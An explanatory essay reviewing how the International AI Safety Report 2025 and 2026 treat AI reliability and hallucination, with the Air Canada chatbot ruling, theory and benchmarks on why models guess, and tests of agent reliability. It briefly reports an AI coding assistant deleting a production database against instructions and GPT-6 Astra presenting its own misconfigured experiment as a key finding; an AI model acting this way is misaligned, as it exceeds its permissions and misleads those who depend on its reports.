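# Reliability, hallucination and overreliance in the International AI Safety Report 2025

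## What the 2025 report says about reliability

Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, such as a chatbot that writes, codes and answers questions. It recommends no specific policies. Governments commissioned the work at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and the UK government provided operational support. An interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full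 discretion over its content.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 covers reliability in about four pages, in Section 2.2.1 of the part on malfunctions, which deals with unintended harm. It defines reliability as an AI system's ability to consistently perform its intended function. A hallucination, also called a confabulation, is inaccurate or misleading information from an AI system, such as a false fact or an invented citation. The glossary also defines a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, and an AI agent as a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, with little human oversight.

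The glossary also omits several terms needed to discuss unreliable AI. Abstention is saying "I don't know" instead of answering. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is closely related, and is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

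### The Air Canada case

The section's table of failures includes an example from an airline's website that shows how a wrong answer leads to a loss. For that to happen, usually a system has to produce an error, testing has to miss it, and somebody has to act on it.

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was false, and the answer linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price,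 applied for the refund on 17 November and spent the next few months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, chatbot included. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, static page or chatbot. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, Rivers found, because a customer has no reason to know that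 one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes in the ruling actually give damages of C$670.88. There seem to be two ten-dollar slips in the sums.)

The ruling documents the false answer and the customer's reliance on it, but the lack of testing is more of an inference. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but heard nothing about whether or how the airline had tested it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The wrong answer was live on the website, and the representative wrote of updating the chatbot only after a customer had complained.

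The case is weak evidence about general-purpose AI, though. An Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline's chatbot was developed before generative AI was available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article for Canadian lawyers in National Magazine. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the ruling by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the chatbot was rule-based and matched scripted replies to keywords. If so, the error was in the script and was not a model's hallucination.

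The table also misdescribes the error as "non-existent reduced fare policies for bereaved passengers". Air Canada does have reduced fares for bereaved passengers, but the chatbot was wrong about when a customer could apply for them. The report cites a journal commentary on the case instead of the ruling, which may explain the mistake. The case still illustrates how an error can lead to harm, but it cannot count as an example of a general-purpose model hallucinating.

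It also leaves open how a court would treat a customer who should have known that the chatbot might be wrong. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats the ruling as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Speaking to National Magazine, Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice when you know such systems can be unreliable. Moffatt did not face that question, but someone who sues over a chatbot's answer today might.

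### What Section 2.2.1 contains

The International AI Safety Report 2025 sorts reliability failures into three kinds. Hallucinations include the airline example and legal briefs that cite non-existent precedent. Failures of common-sense reasoning are cases where a model gets a basic calculation wrong or cannot infer a simple causal relationship. Failures of contextual knowledge include inaccurate medical information and outdated accounts of events. These kinds overlap, because inaccurate medical information is also a hallucination by the section's own definition.

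Bengio also writes that language models introduce bugs into code and make confusing or misleading edits, which can be a particular problem for novice programmers. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Perry and colleagues found that programmers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code without realising it, but notes that models had improved substantially since then. The possible harms include physical and psychological injury to individuals, legal and financial damage to organisations, and misinformation that affects how governments make decisions.

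For the causes, the writers lean on one paper. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that people who debate AI policy tend to assume that the systems work. To show how often they don't, they went through a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which reports blamed a failure of the technology for the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

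- impossible tasks, where no system could do the job;
- engineering failures, such as bad design or missing safety features;
- failures that appear after deployment, for instance when conditions change;
- communication failures, where a developer or vendor overstates or misrepresents what a product can do.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 attributes reliability problems to two causes, technical limitations and misconceptions. In the first case, the model cannot do the task dependably. In the second, people who misunderstand what a model can do rely on it too much or apply it to tasks it cannot perform, and weak guardrails do little to stop them. The executive summary traces such misunderstandings to limited "AI literacy", misleading advertising and miscommunication. The report adds that both causes get worse because companies have an incentive to release models and products before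 anyone has evaluated them adequately.

The evidence here is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The cases that Raji and colleagues collected all date from 2021 or earlier. Their leading examples include Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and a face recognition match that led to a wrongful arrest. These systems perform narrow tasks, unlike chatbots, which attempt whatever a user types. Raji was also a member of the 2025 report's writing group, and the report cites no source for its sentence about release incentives. The claims may still be right, and it is plausible that companies face pressure to release products early. But the claims are expert judgement extended from older products, and a reader might mistake them for measurements of current ones.

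Up to this point, the report presents as findings how general-purpose AI fails, that these failures have hurt people, and what causes them. It states just as firmly that existing guardrails are not fail-proof and that tests before release miss some problems. For example, a model's reliance on outdated information may only show up in real use. The rest of the section mostly lists problems nobody has solved.

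The largest of these is how well existing mitigations work. Researchers had proposed many ways to reduce hallucination by the end of 2024, but the report says there is "no robust evidence on the efficacy of these methods". Part of the trouble is that without a dependable measure of how often a model fails, nobody can show that a fix has made it fail less. New tools were arriving, including an "AI Safety Benchmark" from a consortium of academic and industry researchers, and COMPL-AI, a framework for checking models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Incident databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor record failures after release. According to the report, these efforts are unlikely to find every problem because people use the same model in so many ways. The section gives no failure rate for any system, and the executive summary says that evidence on how common the different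 failures are is still limited.

Policymakers have no standard practices to draw on for predicting, identifying and mitigating reliability failures. Without standard requirements for testing a model and documenting its limits, a government cannot easily verify a developer's claim that a product is reliable, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 calls such verification a prerequisite for effective AI policy. Where good practices do exist, companies may have little incentive to follow them, and there are too few bodies that could check compliance and too few evaluators with the right mix of social and technical skills. Governments also want to discourage inflated claims and overreliance without blocking innovation. The report says that reducing overreliance requires assessing and improving users' AI literacy, and that older safety-critical industries may have useful tools that could be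 adapted, though AI may be moving too fast for an easy transfer. The section does not say how far improving literacy would reduce overreliance, and apart from the programmers who did not notice their insecure code, it has little evidence on how users behave.

### What changed in February 2026

The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It still covers reliability, and its assessment is more optimistic. It reports that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, that many kinds of failure, including hallucination, had become less likely, and that commercial deployment had grown greatly as a result. It also reports that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

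The most direct evidence of improved reliability in that section is a chart of models' scores by release date on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Leading models still gave confident wrong answers on this benchmark "at significant rates". A test of factual recall is also a narrow basis for judging reliability in general, although the spread of commercial use also suggests that reliability has improved.

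The 2025 report's table of failures has five categories, up from three in the earlier version. Inaccurate medical information and outdated information are now listed under hallucination, which removes the earlier overlap. The table keeps basic reasoning failures and adds failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and failures among several agents working together. The wording of the Air Canada entry is unchanged.

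The most visible addition in the International AI Safety Report 2025 is its discussion of agents. The report argues that an agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's because the agent acts directly, so people have fewer chances to step in. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot gave a wrong answer, but the customer still made the purchase. When agents work in teams, one agent's error can pass to the next, and agents built on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way, though the report says that evidence of this from deployed systems is limited.

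The 2026 section also gives much more weight to what goes on inside models. It says that even developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, anticipate particular failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. Agents and model internals are prominent in the 2026 section but not in the 2025 one, although other chapters of the 2025 report cover both.

The reliability section has given less attention to users with each edition. In the interim edition of May 2024, the equivalent section was about "product functionality issues", which Bengio defined as confusion or misinformation about what a system can do. In the January 2025 edition, users' misconceptions were one of the two causes it gave. The 2026 reliability section mentions people's tendency to trust confident-sounding output only in passing, and the evidence on overreliance and automation bias is in a separate section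 on human autonomy. That evidence is better than anything in the 2025 section, but a policymaker who reads only the reliability section will get a more technical picture of the problem than the 2025 report gave.

The change on mitigation is subtler. The 2025 report said that nobody had robust evidence that the fixes for hallucination worked. Bengio and colleagues now accept that some techniques can reduce failure rates, such as training on difficult inputs or supplementing a model's answers with information from an external database. They still find that no combination of methods ensures the reliability that critical domains require.

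The International AI Safety Report 2025 also lists liability as a policy problem, because it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred if several agents were involved. Rivers was able to decide the Air Canada case by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's own website. That reasoning is harder to apply if one company's agent makes a mistake that leads another company's agent to spend a customer's money.

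## Why models state falsehoods and what reduces them

The 2025 report traces reliability failures to technical limitations and misconceptions, but that doesn't explain why a chatbot that lacks a fact so often makes one up instead of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation, which attributes the problem to two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model that has learned the patterns of a huge collection of text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, published in Nature with new experiments.

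### Errors from pretraining

False statements in the training data are an obvious suspect. Kalai and colleagues set them aside by assuming that every training document is true, and prove that errors appear anyway. They compare writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so anyone can turn it into a judge by accepting the texts it rates as likely. If the model makes a bad judge, it must also make a bad writer:

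err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets.
- err is the probability that a text the model writes belongs to E.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of texts the judge gets wrong. Half of its test consists of valid texts from the training distribution and half of random errors from E. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
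- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The judge can fail in two ways. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them a low probability. A calibrated model still gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does, and when errors far outnumber valid texts, most of that probability goes to errors. Calibration is a reasonable assumption here because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would improve the model's predictions.

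One person's birthday can serve as a check on the bound. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half of its test wrong. No date clears the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

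Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for birthdays in general. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations that occur once approximates the chance that the next observation is something new. When many birthdays appear only once, many others are missing from the data, and the model can only guess those. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the model forgetting facts it saw only once.

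The full theorem also subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed 20% falls to about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each has only one phrasing, and that the training data contain questions like the ones users ask. The paper acknowledges that the last assumption is unrealistic, but says errors are likely to be more common where it fails.

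The theory fits some hallucinations better than others. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, and capitals appear often in training data. Most references to books and articles should also appear repeatedly, because authors publicise their work, yet models notoriously invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent such facts badly. In a clearer case of poor representation from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because models process chunks of text instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, got it right. Poor representation is a plausible explanation for invented references, but it means the birthday theorem probably doesn't explain the fake precedents in legal briefs, which are among the 2025 report's main examples.

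### Why post-training does not stop the guessing

The bound applies to calibrated models, and developers can deliberately break calibration in post-training by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and the tenth, WildBench, gave very little.

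Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are Kalai and colleagues' results, and the last is right answers minus wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly, and had scored lower before because it abstained.

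The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2), so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

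Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the fix reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer focused on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a mistake, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the fix, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, and all four scored below zero when a mistake lost them 3 or 9 points, which is worse than never answering.

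I would put less weight on this half of the theory as an explanation of today's hallucinations. The benchmarks do reward guessing, but neither version of the paper trains the same model under both scoring rules, so it is unclear how much less models would guess if the benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

Some prominent benchmarks now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, which is equivalent to t = 0.5. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the firm then added the test to its headline Intelligence Index and dropped MMLU-Pro,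 which gives no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page still listed the test in the index in September 2026, alongside Humanity's Last Exam, which has ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Anthropic has reported a net score with the same one-point penalty. This is progress, but Kalai and colleagues want a range of stated penalties rather than a single fixed one.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

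OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucinations are inevitable for any model that a computer can run. To prove this, they list all such models and all possible inputs, then define the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second on the second, and so on.

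They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof doesn't work. It assigns input k to model number k mod (k+1), which is just k, so it guarantees each model only one failure. A list that keeps returning to every model would fix this. The bigger problem is that the proof defines the correct answers to differ from the models' outputs, and counts "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination isn't inevitable in the ordinary sense. Their example is a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. The practical question is how many useful answers a developer has to give up to avoid a false one.

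### What happens inside a model

Anthropic's researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model's internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another. They found that a "can't answer" response is on by default, and that features for familiar names switch it off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model invented an answer for Batkin.

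The same switch can misfire without any interference. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the model's habit of abstaining, which came from post-training, but the model lacked information about Karpathy's papers.

Other researchers try to catch hallucinations as they happen. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and flag the question if the meanings vary widely. This catches arbitrary inventions but can miss an error that the model repeats every time. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to spot invented names, dates and citations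 from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On Llama 3.3 70B, their classifier scored 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A developer still can't use any of this to list a model's future mistakes. Circuit tracing explains one prompt at a time, after the fact, and Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Developers may know that a familiar name can switch off a refusal, but not which names will do so wrongly. That depends on how strongly the model recognises each name and how much it knows about the person, and the only dependable way to find out is to ask the model the question. Detectors that score well on tested inputs may also fail on new ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that classifiers trained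 on one dataset often failed on others. These limits are consistent with Bengio's conclusion in the 2026 edition that developers often cannot anticipate particular failures.

### Current hallucination rates

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 45. The 5 wrong answers are 5% of all the questions, but 10% of the 50 that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate the second way.

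By that measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, at 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark a year earlier, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The best net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 4.8 to 54 over the same year, even though the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

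But the model with the most right answers still guesses often. In the table, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon and both net scores are published figures, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
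| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 can answer more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it can't, it usually guesses. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Newer models don't always guess less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that the hallucination rate of Opus 5 rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

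A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the original version of the test was 1%, from the very small MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined almost everything. Developers' own figures also need careful reading. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers said that the technical document for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark.

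Measured error rates are much higher in longer conversations. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding to models, had another model ask follow-ups, and required citations. They judged coding responses as a whole. In the other subjects, they extracted individual claims and checked whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. For the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, about 30% of claims failed. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, also with search. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

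These rates are also not comparable with the Omniscience rates, because Fan and colleagues count a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. They don't count a claim that accurately repeats an outdated source, whereas the 2025 report counts outdated information as a reliability failure. In a check of only ten responses, their automated judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

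*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids some of these disputes by testing models against a reference world in which the truth is known. On a subset chosen for its difficulty, OpenAI's older o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%. The differences are small, but these results show no sign of the rapid progress seen on Omniscience.

### Search, retrieval and training

The 2025 report found no robust evidence that methods for reducing hallucination worked. That was probably too harsh even then on retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, since some of the supportive studies that Kalai and colleagues cite date from 2020 and 2021. The evidence is now much stronger. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. They also cite a SimpleQA accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking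 with search. GPT-5 got 49% in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which used default settings and presumably no search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, which leaves little room for improvement beyond 95.1%.

Search helps a model find a source much more than it helps the model report what it says accurately. Fan and colleagues describe a model that correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but called its questions time-sensitive, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the reference exists would miss this error. Search also doesn't stop models from miscounting letters, and when it finds no clear answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

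The evidence on training is more mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also cite one in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it. Fan and colleagues cite a warning that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. In their own tests, letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucination, but more reasoning did not reliably reduce it further.

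Training for calibrated confidence looks more promising. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state their confidence in each answer. Models earned one point for a correct answer and, whether right or wrong, lost the squared gap between their confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, but the same answer at 10% loses only 0.01. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The model still gives the wrong answer, so the benefit depends on whether the software abstains at low confidence or the user takes the warning seriously.

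## Measuring reliability before and after release

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The 2025 report cites this result and a later analysis that ranked the model much lower. In that analysis, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that the top-10% figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and so made a weak comparison group. GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile against July candidates and at about the 62nd against first-time takers. Against those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

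GPT-4 is long obsolete, and its bar exam percentile no longer matters. A better comparison group makes a model's percentile more accurate, but the exam still leaves out parts of legal work. Candidates answer from memory, about invented facts, with no client and no need to look up a case. A model could score in the top 10% and still write a brief full of precedents that don't exist.

A model may also do well on an exam because it has seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions, and judged that 13.8% of them had leaked into training data. When the researchers reworded questions, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average and by 19.8 points in law. Rewording can make a question harder by accident, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Sensitivity to wording would still matter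 in practice, because real clients don't phrase their problems like exam questions.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share of successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this misses most of what an engineer means by reliability. The team, from Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and car makers assess their systems, and drew out four dimensions:

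- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a database changes its date format or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence tells you when it will fail.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are. Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions, failed on this one.

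To measure consistency of outcomes, they run a task several times, find the success rate p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always fails gets 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because both are fully predictable. The table compares this score with two other ways to summarise five runs, which are treated as independent.

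| Success rate on a task | Consistency score | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | over 99.99% | 77% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who reports the third column can make an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts look nearly perfect. That number is fair if someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It's the wrong number for an airline's refund agent, which gets one attempt per customer.

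The score also distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the other 40% scores 1, and its operator can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, and its operator has no safe subset of tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

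Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble with reworded requests. Rule violations were much rarer in the newest models, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

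Calibration improved noticeably, but a well-calibrated agent can still leave its user with no idea which results to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. To show which results need checking, an agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Recent models did better on this measure on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

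These results are compatible with the 2026 edition's finding that AI systems had generally become more reliable, because a model can give more right answers overall and still give different answers when it repeats a task.

The way the metrics are calculated may also explain part of the flat trend. The consistency score is lowest at a 50% success rate, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0, even though most people would call that progress. Predictability can also fall as success rates rise, because the overall score measures it by the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If an agent always reports its average success rate p as its confidence, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90% and 0.25 at 50%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but that is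 only partly true.

Other features of the measurements make agents look more reliable than they are. With only five runs, chance agreement inflates the consistency score, so an agent with a true score of 0.36 will measure about 0.49 on average. The researchers also removed most of the randomness from models' outputs where the settings allowed it, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of an agent tuned for accuracy. The safety formula multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, so an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a minor rule in 4%. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters.

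The evidence is also narrow. The study used two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and another AI model to judge safety. It predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since wrong answer keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident. Faulty tests are not rare. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, graded three as flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four.

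Reliability needs a separate measure because two models with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy is also consistent, but reply that models are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Their reply is now weaker for narrow tests, since the best models get close to 100% on several of them, but it still holds for whole pieces of work.

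### Tests on real work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. Epoch tested six models, including this one, on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart say each model had roughly the context a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

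*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that output from the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

For example, while running a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the finished report would have had to check the experiment's setup to notice the mistake.

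In a November 2026 round, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, even though the first two topped Epoch's index of general capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index.

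Eleven tasks at one small organisation can't represent office work in general, and a single attempt doesn't measure consistency. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Dropping it suits a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average.

A larger test gives a similar result, though with faster progress. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025.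 The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The stronger models released since then may well score higher.

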